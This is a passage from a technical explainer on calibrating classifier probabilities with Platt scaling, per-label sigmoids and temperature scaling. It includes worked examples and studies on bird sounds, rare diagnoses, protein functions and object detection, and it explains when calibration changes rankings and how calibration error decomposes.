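### Why labels need different corrections

Base rates often change between training and use, and they change by different amounts for different labels. A bird species might call in 2% of the training clips and in 20% of the clips from a particular wetland. If the score distributions for positives and for negatives stay the same, the correction under Bayes' rule is to add the difference between the log-odds of the two base rates, here 2.5, to every logit for that species. A species as common at the wetland as in training needs no shift.

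Loss weighting shifts the logits just as undersampling does. To stop a network from ignoring a rare label, people often multiply the loss on its positive examples by a weight w. This is equivalent to keeping only a share 1/w of the negatives, so the label's logits come out too high by log w. A common choice for w is the ratio of negatives to positives. For a label with a base rate of 1%, this ratio is 99 and the logits end up 4.6 too high, so the network outputs 0.5 where the true probability is 1%. For a label with a base rate of 50%, w is 1 and nothing needs correcting. An intercept of −log w removes the error exactly, but each label needs its own. Some multi-label networks use asymmetric losses, which treat positives and negatives differently in more complicated ways. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding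 by Cheng and Vasconcelos that popular losses of this kind are not strictly proper, so they don't guarantee calibrated outputs.

Labelling errors also vary from label to label, and giving each label its own sigmoid corrects them only partly. If the training labels miss 30% of fractures, the network learns to output 0.7q, where q is the true probability of a fracture. When q is small, adding 0.36 to the logit corrects this almost exactly. At q = 0.9, however, the network outputs 0.63, and the logit would have to rise by 1.7.

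This assumes that the calibration labels are right. If they miss the same 30%, the sigmoid will reproduce the error, and a test on equally faulty labels won't reveal it. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, find a related problem where annotators disagree. If three radiologists out of five see pneumonia, a majority vote records "yes". Probabilities calibrated on such votes can look well calibrated when tested on other majority votes and still be far from the annotators' actual split. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) fits Platt scaling to imperfect labels by replacing the log loss with an estimate of the loss on clean labels.

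### Ten minutes of birdsong

Schwinger and colleagues tested separate sigmoids on four networks that identify birds in five-second audio clips, where several species may call at once. Three of the networks (AudioProtoPNet, BirdMAE and a ConvNeXt) were trained on Xeno-Canto, a public archive of mostly recordings aimed at particular birds. The fourth, Perch v2, was trained on a larger collection. The seven test sets come from microphones left running in the field, and each contains 21 to 132 species. An eighth set, POW, has 48 species and was used for validation.

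The model with the best ranking was not the best calibrated. AudioProtoPNet had the highest average precision over all the test clips, 41.4%, but its probabilities were 4.4 percentage points too high on average. Perch v2 came second with 39.2%, and its probabilities were only 0.9 points too low on average. However, its calibration varied widely between places, with an ECE ranging from 1.4 points on the test set SSW to 22.5 on POW.

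The study then compared two ways of fitting the sigmoids. One gave every species its own slope and intercept, fitted on the first ten minutes of each dataset and tested on the rest. The other fitted a single slope and intercept on POW and applied them everywhere, since POW's species differ from those in the test sets. Schwinger and colleagues report the results as a signed miscalibration score, which is negative when probabilities are too low. In percentage points, for two of the test sets:

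| Test set | Model | Raw | Shared sigmoid from POW | Sigmoid per species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UHH | Perch v2 | −15.93 | −12.92 | −2.24 |
| UHH | ConvNeXt | −16.08 | −14.75 | −15.45 |
| UHH | AudioProtoPNet | −1.20 | −12.41 | −0.72 |
| PER | Perch v2 | −10.93 | −10.69 | −6.96 |
| PER | ConvNeXt | −10.99 | −9.05 | −9.55 |
| PER | AudioProtoPNet | 6.16 | −7.07 | −0.03 |
| PER | BirdMAE | 12.11 | −5.48 | 0.16 |

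Giving each label its own sigmoid brought the score closer to zero for nearly every combination of model and dataset. On UHH, Perch v2 clearly improved but the ConvNeXt barely did, and the shared sigmoid made AudioProtoPNet's score ten times worse.

These numbers are weaker evidence about calibration than they seem, because the score adds up the same gaps as ECE but keeps their signs. For each species, the sum over bins reduces to the average prediction minus the species' frequency. Predictions that are too high can therefore cancel predictions that are too low, both within a species and between species. On UHH, AudioProtoPNet's raw predictions had a score of −1.2 but an ECE of 14.2. ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of the signed score, so the model's ECE after the shared sigmoid was at least 12.4, but it may have been higher or lower than the raw 14.2.

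The score also favours Platt scaling, because a completed fit makes the average prediction equal the observed frequency on the calibration data, however good or bad the individual probabilities are. A score near zero on the remaining recordings therefore mostly means that the species called about as often later as in the first ten minutes. Schwinger and colleagues don't report ECE after scaling, so we can't tell how much the individual probabilities improved.

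Moving to a new location explains only part of the shared sigmoid's failures. Even on POW, where the sigmoid was fitted, AudioProtoPNet's score went from −6.9 to −17.6. This is probably because the fit weights every species equally, while the score weights species by their number of positives. An intercept that suits dozens of rarely heard species will be too low for a few common ones.

The fits may also not have reached their minimum. The study used Adam, a standard optimizer, for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Adam moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so no parameter could move much further than 1. A species that needed an intercept of 2.5 would not have got it. This might explain the ConvNeXt's result on UHH. Temperature scaling with one temperature per species brought the model's score there to −4.1. Temperature scaling is Platt scaling without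 an intercept, so a completed Platt fit would have had at least as low a log loss on those ten minutes. Either the Platt fit stopped early, or those ten minutes were too unlike the rest.

### Too few positives

Ten minutes of sound is 120 clips, and a given species may not call in any of them. If it doesn't, every target is 0, so the fit has no minimum and the intercept decreases without limit. Platt's softened targets prevent this, but every target is then 1/122. The best slope is 0, so the sigmoid gives every clip a probability of 0.8% and discards whatever the network had learned about that species.

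With a few positives, the fit exists but is noisy. For a rare label, the curvature of the loss with respect to the intercept is at most about N₊, the number of positives, so the standard error of the intercept is at least about 1/√N₊, however many negatives there are. This lower bound is 0.1 with 100 positives and 0.35 with eight. At 0.35, a 95% interval for the odds extends by a factor of two in either direction. With two positives, the factor is four.

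Shakhovska, Chopyak and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Classification of Cryopathy Syndromes*, show what can happen to rare classes in practice. They used blood tests from 2,686 patients to distinguish 14 diagnoses related to cold-sensitive blood proteins. Their classifier was an ensemble of decision trees, not a neural network, and they fitted a separate sigmoid for each diagnosis on data kept out of training. These are nine of the 14 results:

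| Diagnosis | Test cases out of 533 | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunodeficiency-related disease | 144 | 0.140 | 0.004 |
| Cryovasculitis | 135 | 0.121 | 0.107 |
| Raynaud | 50 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| Systemic vasculitis | 38 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Cold allergy | 32 | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| Reactive arthritis | 25 | 0.018 | 0.033 |
| Scleroderma | 15 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| Hepatitis C | 11 | 0.057 | 0.043 |
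| Chronic hepatitis | 8 | 0.041 | 0.045 |

ECE fell for the three largest classes and for hepatitis C, and rose for the other ten. Shakhovska and colleagues attribute this to the small number of positives, a natural explanation that doesn't fit the figures very well.

Chronic hepatitis accounts for eight of 533 cases, a frequency of 1.5% with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. If all the predictions for it fall into one bin, chance alone moves its ECE by about 0.005, so the rise from 0.041 to 0.045 is within the noise. But an ECE of 0.045 is about nine times the noise. Giving everyone a probability of 1.5% would have produced an ECE close to zero, because the study kept the proportions of the diagnoses the same in its training and test data. From Raynaud downwards, the error after calibration also climbs steadily as the classes shrink, without exception among 12 diagnoses, whereas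 noise would have scattered the values. A fit that stopped too early would produce this pattern, since the rarest classes need the lowest intercepts and those have the furthest to move.

The best result in the table, an ECE of 0.004, is also suspicious. With 533 predictions spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 0.04 for a diagnosis this common. The lower value suggests that nearly all the patients ended up in one bin, with a predicted probability close to the base rate of 27%. Such predictions are calibrated but almost useless to a doctor. The ensemble may not have been capable of better ones, since it named the right diagnosis only 27% of the time.

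ECE can also make a rare label look better calibrated than it is. Patel and colleagues describe an image classifier with 1,000 classes whose average ECE per class was 0.0004. The figure was so low because almost all of the predictions for any one class are correctly close to zero, and these dominate the average. Counting only predictions above the class's base rate raised it to 0.049. This probably explains why Schwinger and colleagues found, to their surprise, that rare bird species seemed better calibrated than common ones.

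### Borrowing from other labels

Labels with few positives can share a sigmoid with others. This replaces a noisy estimate with a biased one, which is a good trade as long as the labels err in similar ways. Patel and colleagues tried it on multiclass image models with only 1,000 calibration images:

| Dataset and measure | Raw | Separate sigmoids | One shared sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ECE of the top class | 0.075 | 0.104 | 0.046 |
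| CIFAR-100, ECE per class | 0.111 | 0.092 | 0.082 |
| ImageNet, ECE of the top class | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.042 |
| ImageNet, ECE per class | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.057 |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each separate sigmoid was fitted on about one positive example, and the top-class error nearly tripled. Sharing one sigmoid across classes avoided most of that increase, though on ImageNet it was still slightly worse than no calibration. Separate sigmoids did better than the shared one on the per-class measure, which leaves out predictions below the base rate.

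The classes in these datasets are equally common, which suits calibrating them together. Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2022), in *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods*, report that calibrating each class separately typically works better than calibrating all classes the same way, especially when the training data are imbalanced. A compromise is to calibrate only similar labels together. Patel and colleagues suggest grouping classes with similar base rates. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) proposes grouping classes by how often the model predicts them, but its results don't use this grouping unless stated otherwise, so they provide little evidence for it.

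Shrinkage does this by degrees. Each label keeps its own parameters, but we pull them towards a shared value, and we pull harder when the label has few positives. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logit Adjustment*, use a standard formula for this. If â is a label's own estimated offset and μ is the average offset of labels with similar frequency, the new offset is

(1 − λ)â + λμ, where λ = σ²/(σ² + ν²)

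Here σ² is the variance of the label's own estimate and ν² is the variance of the true intercepts in its group. If those intercepts have a standard deviation of 0.5, so that ν² = 0.25, and σ² is taken as 1/N₊, the estimate for a label with two positives moves two thirds of the way to the group average. The estimate moves one third of the way with eight positives and 4% with 100. Wang and colleagues used the formula to improve the ranking of rare classes, so their results don't show how much it helps calibration.

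*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on calibration. Its method divides all logits by one temperature, then gives each class its own slope and intercept. A penalty for moving these away from 1 and 0 grows with the number of classes and shrinks as calibration examples are added. For DenseNet-161 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the temperature alone lowered the log loss by 0.035. Separate slopes and intercepts lowered it by 0.037 with the penalty but raised it by 0.007 without. For LeNet on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the temperature alone lowered it by 0.023, while separate slopes and intercepts lowered it by 0.073 with the penalty and 0.076 without. So separate parameters can help, but with 1,000 classes they raised the loss unless penalized. These models use a softmax and fit all the classes jointly,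 but the same penalty could be added to separate sigmoids.

The last option is not to give a label its own sigmoid. One can decide this for each label by cross-validation, keeping the new sigmoid only if it lowers the log loss on examples it wasn't fitted to. With two or three positives, even that comparison is mostly luck, and the raw output or a sigmoid shared by a group of labels is the safer default.

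### What separate fits ignore

Even if each label's probability is calibrated, multiplying them can give the wrong probability for a combination of labels. If two findings always occur together and each has a probability of 0.5, the probability of seeing both is 0.5, but multiplying gives 0.25. Henning and colleagues note that multiplying per-label probabilities is still the standard way to get the probability of a whole set of labels. With thousands of labels, the product also becomes so small that its calibration is very hard to check.

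Some labels imply others. A protein that binds purine nucleotides necessarily binds nucleotides, so the predicted probability of binding nucleotides should be at least as high as that of binding purine nucleotides. In *Consistent probabilistic outputs for protein function prediction*, Obozinski, Lanckriet and colleagues (2008) predicted 2,931 functions for 2,000 proteins. They used a separate logistic regression for each function, much like Platt scaling but with the scores of several SVMs as inputs. In 11% of 8.8 million pairs of a general function and a more specific one, the specific function received the higher probability. The difference was more than 0.5 in 4,645 pairs.

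Even if each label is calibrated separately, a protein can get a probability of 0.6 for a specific function and 0.2 for the general function that includes it. Calibration requires that about 60% of all proteins given 0.6 for the specific function have it, and that about 20% of all proteins given 0.2 for the general function have it. Both can be true even when one protein belongs to both groups.

Obozinski and colleagues compared 11 ways to repair the probabilities afterwards. One of the best was isotonic regression. In this setting, it finds the set of probabilities closest to the originals in which no specific function has a higher probability than the general function it belongs to. It usually improved precision as well as consistency, whereas many of the others lowered precision.

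Where the links between labels are looser, a calibration map could learn them by letting every label's probability depend on every label's logit. This takes L(L + 1) parameters instead of 2L, which for 100 labels means 10,100 instead of 200. Berta and colleagues tried the multiclass version on five CIFAR-100 networks. Without a penalty it overfitted badly, raising the log loss by 8 to 38. With a penalty it beat the version with separate slopes and intercepts on four networks and tied on the fifth. The gain was 0.054 on LeNet and at most 0.014 on the others.

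## Why does the ranking stay the same, and when does it change?

A sigmoid with a positive slope never reorders the examples scored for one label. Take two examples with logits z₁ > z₂. The difference between their new logits is

(az₁ + b) − (az₂ + b) = a(z₁ − z₂)

The difference between two examples' new logits is a times the difference between their original logits, because the intercept cancels. If a is positive, the example with the higher original logit therefore also has the higher new logit. It also gets the higher probability, because the sigmoid's derivative, σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), is positive everywhere, which makes the sigmoid strictly increasing. Examples with equal logits get equal probabilities.

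AUC depends only on how positives rank relative to negatives, so Platt scaling can't change it. Average precision and precision among the top k depend on which examples rank at or above each position in the list, so they stay the same too. The ROC curve is also identical, although each point now corresponds to a different threshold.

We can check this on the 1,000 examples used to fit the sigmoid earlier. From the lowest logit to the highest, the five groups contain 15, 36, 76, 124 and 164 positives, and 185, 164, 124, 76 and 36 negatives. A positive at a logit of 4 outscores the 549 negatives in the lower groups and ties with 36. Since a tie counts as half, that makes 549 + 18 = 567. For positives in the other groups the counts are 511, 411, 267 and 92.5. The total is

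164 × 567 + 124 × 511 + 76 × 411 + 36 × 267 + 15 × 92.5 = 198,587.5

There are 415 × 585 = 242,775 positive-negative pairs, and the AUC is 0.818. The fitted probabilities rise through the groups in the same order, from 0.08 to 0.82, so the AUC is the same after Platt scaling.

The proof does not depend on the labels or on how well the sigmoid fits. A sigmoid fitted to 20 examples, or to faulty labels, gives the same AUC as the ideal one as long as its slope is positive, so an unchanged AUC is not evidence that the calibration worked.

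### What changes at a fixed cut-off

Many measures first turn each probability into a yes or a no. Prati and Johari separate these from ranking measures because the order of the scores doesn't determine them without a decision rule. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the network predicts "yes" when its logit z is at least 0. After Platt scaling, it predicts "yes" when az + b is at least 0. If the slope a is positive, this means z ≥ −b/a. On the 1,000 examples, where a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, the boundary moves from a logit of 0 to a logit of 1.

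The 200 examples at a logit of 0 therefore switch from "yes" to "no". Only 76 of them are positive, so the switch corrects 124 predictions and spoils 76. F1 in this table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Average precision | 0.709 | 0.709 |
| Precision among the top 200 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 0.713 | 0.761 |
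| Precision at 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.720 |
| Recall at 0.5 | 0.877 | 0.694 |
| F1 at 0.5 | 0.717 | 0.707 |

Accuracy and precision rise, while recall and F1 fall. Applying the same scaling to the cut-off restores the old decisions. An old cut-off t becomes σ(a log(t/(1−t)) + b), so 0.5 becomes 0.38. A hand-tuned cut-off also needs this conversion, or calibration will change the model's decisions.

Without an intercept, scaling doesn't change decisions at 0.5, because a logit of 0 divided by any temperature is still 0. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, reports that a single fitted temperature cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the false-alarm or miss rates. At a fixed cut-off of 0.9, though, a temperature would change the decisions.

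The intercept can also change which predictions look most confident. Confidence in a yes-or-no answer is the larger of p and 1 − p, and systems often send their least confident answers to a person. If two examples have logits of 3 and −2, the network is 95% confident in its "yes" to the first and 88% confident in its "no" to the second. The slope and intercept above lower these to 73% and 82%, so a reviewer with time for one case would now get the first example instead of the second, even though the first still has the higher probability of being positive. *Safety-Flag* found no such change in the order of confidence, again because its temperature scaling had no intercept.

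### When the order within a label changes

The proof needs a positive slope, and the fit doesn't guarantee one. At a slope of 0, the best sigmoid gives every example the base rate N₊/N, where N is the total number of examples. With targets of 1 and 0, the gradient of the loss at that point works out as

∂F/∂a = −(N₊N₋/N)(m₊ − m₋)

where m₊ and m₋ are the average logits of the positives and the negatives. Since the loss is convex, its minimum lies on the side where it falls. The fitted slope is therefore positive if the positives in the calibration set have the higher average logit, and negative if they have the lower one. Platt's softened targets don't affect the sign.

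A negative slope reverses the order and turns an AUC of 0.818 into 0.182. It usually means that the classifier ranks examples worse than chance, or that someone has swapped the labels. But an outlier can also make the slope negative, because the slope's sign depends on the average logit of each class. Suppose four positives have logits of 1, 1, 1 and −10, and four negatives all have a logit of 0. The classifier ranks 12 of the 16 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.75. The positives' average logit is −1.75, which is below the negatives' average of 0, so the fitted slope is negative and AUC falls to 0.25.

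Even without outliers, the fit can reverse the ranking for a rare label. Suppose the logits of a label's positives are normally distributed around 1 and those of its negatives around −1, both with a variance of 2. AUC is then 0.84. If the calibration set contains plenty of negatives but only one positive, there is an 8% chance that the positive falls below the negatives' average, which reverses the ranking. With three positives, the chance that their average falls below it is 0.7%. Among 1,000 labels with a single positive each, the fit would reverse the ranking for about 80. Forcing the slope to be positive or rejecting any sigmoid with a negative slope prevents this.

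If the slope is exactly 0, every example gets the same probability and the ranking is lost. AUC becomes 0.5 and average precision drops to the base rate. This happened in the earlier example to the bird species that never called in the calibration clips.

Rounding can also erase part of the order. A computer stores numbers close to 1 with limited precision, so σ(z) becomes exactly 1 at a logit of about 8 in half precision, 17 in single precision and 37 in double precision. In single precision, logits of 18 and 20 both give a probability of 1. A slope of 0.5 turns them into 9 and 10, whose probabilities, 0.99988 and 0.99995, are distinct. AUC computed from stored probabilities may therefore rise after Platt scaling, even though the order of the logits hasn't changed. A slope above 1 can make distinct probabilities round to the same value, which can lower AUC.

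Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, recommend storing scores at higher precision, or adding a tiny amount of random noise to break ties. For a single label with a positive slope, it's simpler to rank by the logits and keep the probabilities for other uses.

Isotonic regression creates ties because it replaces the smooth curve with steps. Take the four examples from the start, with scores of 0.8 and 0.35 for the positives and 0.4 and 0.1 for the negatives. The negative at 0.4 and the positive at 0.35 are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression merges them and gives both a probability of 0.5. Their pair now counts as half right, and AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.875. On the data used for the fit, merging cannot lower AUC. On new examples, a step may also merge pairs that were in the right order, so AUC can rise or fall. The scikit-learn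 documentation recommends the sigmoid when the ranking must be strictly kept.

The ranking may also change because the classifier itself has changed. The proof compares one classifier's scores before and after Platt scaling, but setting aside data for calibration can mean retraining the classifier on less data. If a team trains on all its data, then retrains on 70% and calibrates on the rest, any difference in AUC between the two versions comes from the retraining. By default, scikit-learn returns the average of several calibrated classifiers. This average isn't an increasing function of any single classifier's score, so it can rank examples differently, and it is often slightly more accurate. The sigmoid preserves the order when scikit-learn is set to keep a single classifier trained on all the data, or when the network is already trained and frozen.

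### Order across labels

Fitting a separate sigmoid to each label can change which label comes first for an example. Suppose a network gives an image a logit of 2 for label A and 1 for label B, or probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73. Label A's sigmoid has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −2, so A's new logit is −1 and its probability falls to 0.27. Label B's sigmoid has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, so its probability stays at 0.73 and B becomes the top label. The sigmoids change how A's scores compare with B's, but the order of the images by either label's score stays the same.

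A flip like this is often an improvement. If both sigmoids are accurate, images with these scores show B far more often than A, so a user who can see only one label should see B. But such flips can change top-label accuracy and any other measure that compares scores between labels.

Whether Platt scaling can change an overall measure therefore depends on how the measure combines the labels. Macro-averaging computes AUC or average precision for each label and takes the mean, which stays the same if every label's figure does. Micro-averaging pools all the pairs of an example and a label into one list, which ranks each label's scores against those of every other label. A third kind of averaging ranks the labels within each example.

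Prati and Johari's small table of four examples and three labels shows the difference:

| Example | True labels | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | A, C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

AUC is 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0.67 for C. B is the label from earlier whose scores rank the examples perfectly but are much too low. Adding 2 to each of B's logits raises its scores to 0.92, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.76. Each label's AUC stays the same, but the pooled AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.72. In example 4, B correctly moves from second place to first. In example 2, it wrongly overtakes C, since C is true there and B isn't. Using one sigmoid for all the labels would have prevented these changes in order, because applying the same increasing function to every score also preserves the order of the pooled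 list.

In *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2021), Dave, Dollár and colleagues measured the effect on LVIS, a collection of photographs with 1,203 object classes. They fitted a separate sigmoid to each class of a trained detector. Pooled average precision rose from 27.8 to 29.5 points out of 100. It rose from 28.2 to 30.0 for frequent classes but fell from 16.1 to 13.1 for rare ones.

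The rare classes probably did worse because of the data used to fit their sigmoids. Many had only a handful of examples, so Dave and colleagues held nothing out and fitted the sigmoids on the detector's own training images. When they fitted them on the evaluation images, which gives an upper bound and not a fair test, the rare classes reached 22.2 points. Better sigmoids could have improved the ranking of the rare classes considerably.

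The same study found that the standard way of scoring detectors could make one class's result depend on another class's scores. To save time, this method kept only the 300 highest-scoring detections in each image across all classes, so raising one class's scores could push another's detections out of the evaluation. Dave and colleagues give an example with a limit of two detections, in which a perfectly calibrated detector assigns a probability of 1 to each of two objects of class A and 0.8 to one object of class B. Keeping the two certain detections scores 1 for A and 0 for B, an average of 0.5. Replacing one of them with the uncertain B detection is less sensible but scores higher, with 0.5 for A and an expected 0.8 for B, an average of 0.65.

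On LVIS, a similar trick raised average precision from 22.6 to 23.8 without changing the detector. Dave and colleagues recommend a limit for each class over the whole dataset instead. Under that rule, applying an increasing transformation to a class's scores does not change its average precision.

### Softmax temperature does the reverse

For multiclass networks, temperature scaling divides all of an example's logits by the same number before the softmax. This keeps the classes within each example in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. It can still change how the examples rank against each other by predicted probability.

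If two images have logits of (4, 0, 0) and (3, 0, −20), then at a temperature of 1 the first class has a probability of 0.965 for the first image and 0.953 for the second. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 0.787 and 0.818, so the second image ranks higher.

The reason is that the two images have different numbers of serious rivals to the top class. Rabanser and Papernot write the top class's probability at temperature T as

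1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/T))

where dⱼ is the gap between the top logit and the logit of rival j. The first image has two rivals, each 4 behind. The second has one rival 3 behind and another so far back that it hardly counts. At a temperature of 1 the closer rival costs the second image more than the two distant ones cost the first. As the temperature rises, the gaps matter less and the number of rivals matters more. The two probabilities cross where 2 exp(−4/T) = exp(−3/T), at a temperature of 1/log 2, or about 1.44. With only two classes there is just one rival, the formula reduces to a sigmoid of the gap divided by T, and no reordering is possible.

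Swaps may be more common than Rabanser and Papernot expect. They argue that the two sums are equal only at isolated temperatures and for finely tuned logits, but the images above remain swapped at every temperature over 1.44. The number of swaps therefore depends on how many pairs change order between a temperature of 1 and the fitted temperature. In their tests on CIFAR-100, though, temperature scaling lowered ECE and barely changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that the swaps were few or cancelled out.

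Even a few swaps matter when a system acts on the order of confidence. Early-exit networks save computation by stopping at an intermediate layer once their confidence passes a threshold. At a temperature of 1, a threshold of 0.96 would let the first of the two images above exit early but not the second. At a temperature of 2, a threshold of 0.8 would let only the second exit early, which no threshold on the original confidences could do. Better calibration doesn't guarantee a better choice of images. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* that calibration alone can't reliably improve these networks, because it treats each exit in isolation and doesn't account for whether later layers would do better.

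In other systems, the reordering is useful. A confidence set lists every class whose probability exceeds a threshold, chosen so that the list nearly always contains the right answer. The lists that different thresholds can produce depend only on the order of all the probabilities across images, so calibration can improve them only by changing that order. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) points out that temperature scaling makes some lists possible that no threshold could produce before, and reports smaller sets after calibration in its experiments.

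Dividing by a sum can also change the ranking in one-versus-rest calibration. Suppose the separate sigmoids give one image 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for three classes and another image 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The first image ranks higher for the first class. Scikit-learn then divides each image's probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one. This gives the first image 0.40 for the first class and the second image 0.625, which reverses the order that the sigmoid had preserved. A multi-label network skips the division, so it doesn't have this problem.

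### Maps that reorder on purpose

Some methods deliberately change the original order. Ma and Blaschko (2021), in *Meta-Cal*, argue that a multiclass calibration method that never changes the top class can't be perfect. With k classes, the top class always has a probability of at least 1/k, even when it is wrong. If we put each prediction in its own bin, each wrong one contributes a gap of at least 1/k, so the calibration error can't fall below (1 − accuracy)/k. For a classifier with ten classes and 80% accuracy, this minimum is 0.02.

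The bound has little bearing on calibration in the usual sense, though, because when each bin holds a single prediction, even a forecaster whose 60% forecasts come true exactly 60% of the time has a large error. Ma and Blaschko's method trains a second model to detect likely mistakes, and gives all the classes equal probability when it finds one. This discards the original answer, even when it was right.

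A more direct way to change the ranking is to let the slope and intercept depend on something other than the score. If one clinic sees a disease ten times as often as another, each clinic can have its own intercept. Two patients with the same logit then get different probabilities, and a patient from the first clinic can rank above one from the second who had a slightly higher logit. Within each clinic the order stays the same. With enough data to fit both sigmoids well, the combined ranking can't be worse than before, because no ranking based on the logit and the clinic is better than ranking by the true probability given both. With little data, noise in the two intercepts can make it worse.

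Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to distance from the training data. Their method, CaliPPer, recalibrates models that predict whether two molecules bind, such as an immune receptor and a fragment of a virus. These models do badly on fragments unlike any they were trained on, and a high score there means less than the same score on familiar ground. For an example with logit z at distance d, the new probability is

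σ(log(π/(1 − π)) + w(d)[a(d) + b(d)z])

where π is the share of positives in the calibration set. The slope b(d) and intercept a(d) come from how often the model's "yes" and "no" predictions are right at that distance. If w(d) is 1, a typical "yes" gets the frequency with which such predictions turn out positive, and so does a typical "no". The weight w(d) is the share of "yes" predictions that are right plus the share of "no" predictions that are right, minus 1, and never less than 0.1. As it shrinks, the probabilities move towards π.

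Suppose half the calibration examples are positive, and the model's typical "yes" and "no" scores are 0.8 and 0.2. Both "yes" and "no" predictions are right 90% of the time close to the training data, but only 60% of the time far from it. Calibration that accounts for this distance then raises a nearby candidate's probability from 0.8 to 0.85 and lowers a distant candidate's from 0.9 to 0.53, which reverses their order. An ordinary sigmoid with a positive slope cannot do this.

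Zheng and colleagues tested CaliPPer on ten models using separate test sets. AUC improved in 22 of 30 combinations of model and test set, and average precision improved in 23. The largest gain in AUC was 0.204, for NetTCR on unfamiliar virus fragments and other targets, and the average gain for unfamiliar targets of immune T cells was 0.066. Gains grew with distance from the training data, and AUC hardly changed close to it, as one would expect if the distance supplied the new information. These models also had a lot of room to improve, since their median AUC on T-cell targets was only about 0.55.

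They also reranked 100 candidate targets for cancer immunotherapy from five patients. None of the original top five had triggered an immune response in the laboratory, while three of the new top five had. Five targets is a very small sample, but in a larger comparison with another model, the number of confirmed targets among the top 50 rose from 22 to 29.

When a model does worse than chance at some distance, the slope b(d) becomes negative. Multiplying it by the small weight of 0.1 leaves it negative, so the formula reverses the order of candidates at similar distances and squeezes their probabilities close together. Zheng and colleagues, however, say that the small weight preserves this order. The method also needs at least 30 calibration examples in each range of distances, including at least eight from the smaller class. If the model is equally reliable at every distance, a(d) and b(d)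 are constant, so CaliPPer reduces to ordinary Platt scaling and the ranking stays the same.

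## What does calibration error measure, and why does it fall?

If Platt scaling leaves a label's ranking unchanged, all of its benefit must come from changing the probabilities. This is easy to see in the 1,000 examples used to fit the sigmoid, because the network's outputs take only five values and each value falls in its own bin of width 0.1. The gaps between the network's probabilities and the observed frequencies, from the lowest logit to the highest, are 0.057, 0.061, 0.120, 0.261 and 0.162. Each of these bins holds a fifth of the examples, so ECE is the average of the gaps, 0.132. After Platt scaling, no gap is larger than 0.0025, and ECE is 0.002.

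### What the slope and the intercept each repair

A slope below 1 corrects overconfidence by pulling every probability towards 0.5, and a slope above 1 does the opposite. The intercept corrects probabilities that are too high or too low across the board. To separate the two effects, we can fit each parameter alone on the 1,000 examples, keeping the slope at 1 or the intercept at 0:

| Logit | Observed frequency | Raw | Intercept only | Slope only | Both |
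|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.075 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.129 | 0.076 |
| −2 | 0.180 | 0.119 | 0.054 | 0.278 | 0.182 |
| 0 | 0.380 | 0.500 | 0.297 | 0.500 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.620 | 0.881 | 0.758 | 0.722 | 0.622 |
| 4 | 0.820 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.871 | 0.818 |
| ECE | | 0.132 | 0.110 | 0.085 | 0.002 |

The best intercept on its own is −0.86. It brings the average prediction down to the base rate of 0.415, but it also lowers the predictions in the two bottom groups, which were already too low. The best slope on its own is 0.48, equivalent to a temperature of about 2.1. It removes the overconfidence but leaves the predictions too high in all five groups. Because every gap then has the same sign, ECE equals the difference between the average prediction and the base rate, 0.500 − 0.415 = 0.085.

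With both parameters, the probabilities move towards 0.27 instead of 0.5, because 0.27 is the only probability that stays the same. It corresponds to z = −1, the only point where the new logit, 0.5z − 0.5, equals the old logit, z.

### Splitting a proper loss in two

ECE compares probabilities with frequencies, regardless of whether those frequencies are far apart or all the same. A proper loss depends on both, and a little algebra separates them. Take a group of examples that all receive the same probability p, of which a share f are positive. Their average Brier score is

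f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term is the calibration error, which here is the squared gap between prediction and frequency. The second is the refinement error, which doesn't contain p. It is 0 if every example in the group has the same outcome and largest if the group is an even mixture of outcomes.

On the 1,000 examples, the squared gaps average 0.023 and the values of f(1 − f) average 0.167, which add up to the network's Brier score of 0.190. Platt scaling cuts the average squared gap to 0.000005. The average of f(1 − f) stays at 0.167 because the five groups still contain the same examples.

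Log loss splits into calibration error and refinement error in the same way. Its calibration error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed frequency f and the prediction p, f log(f/p) + (1 − f) log((1 − f)/(1 − p)), and its refinement error is the entropy of the outcomes in each group. The raw log loss of 0.6247 consists of a calibration error of 0.1172 and a refinement error of 0.5075.

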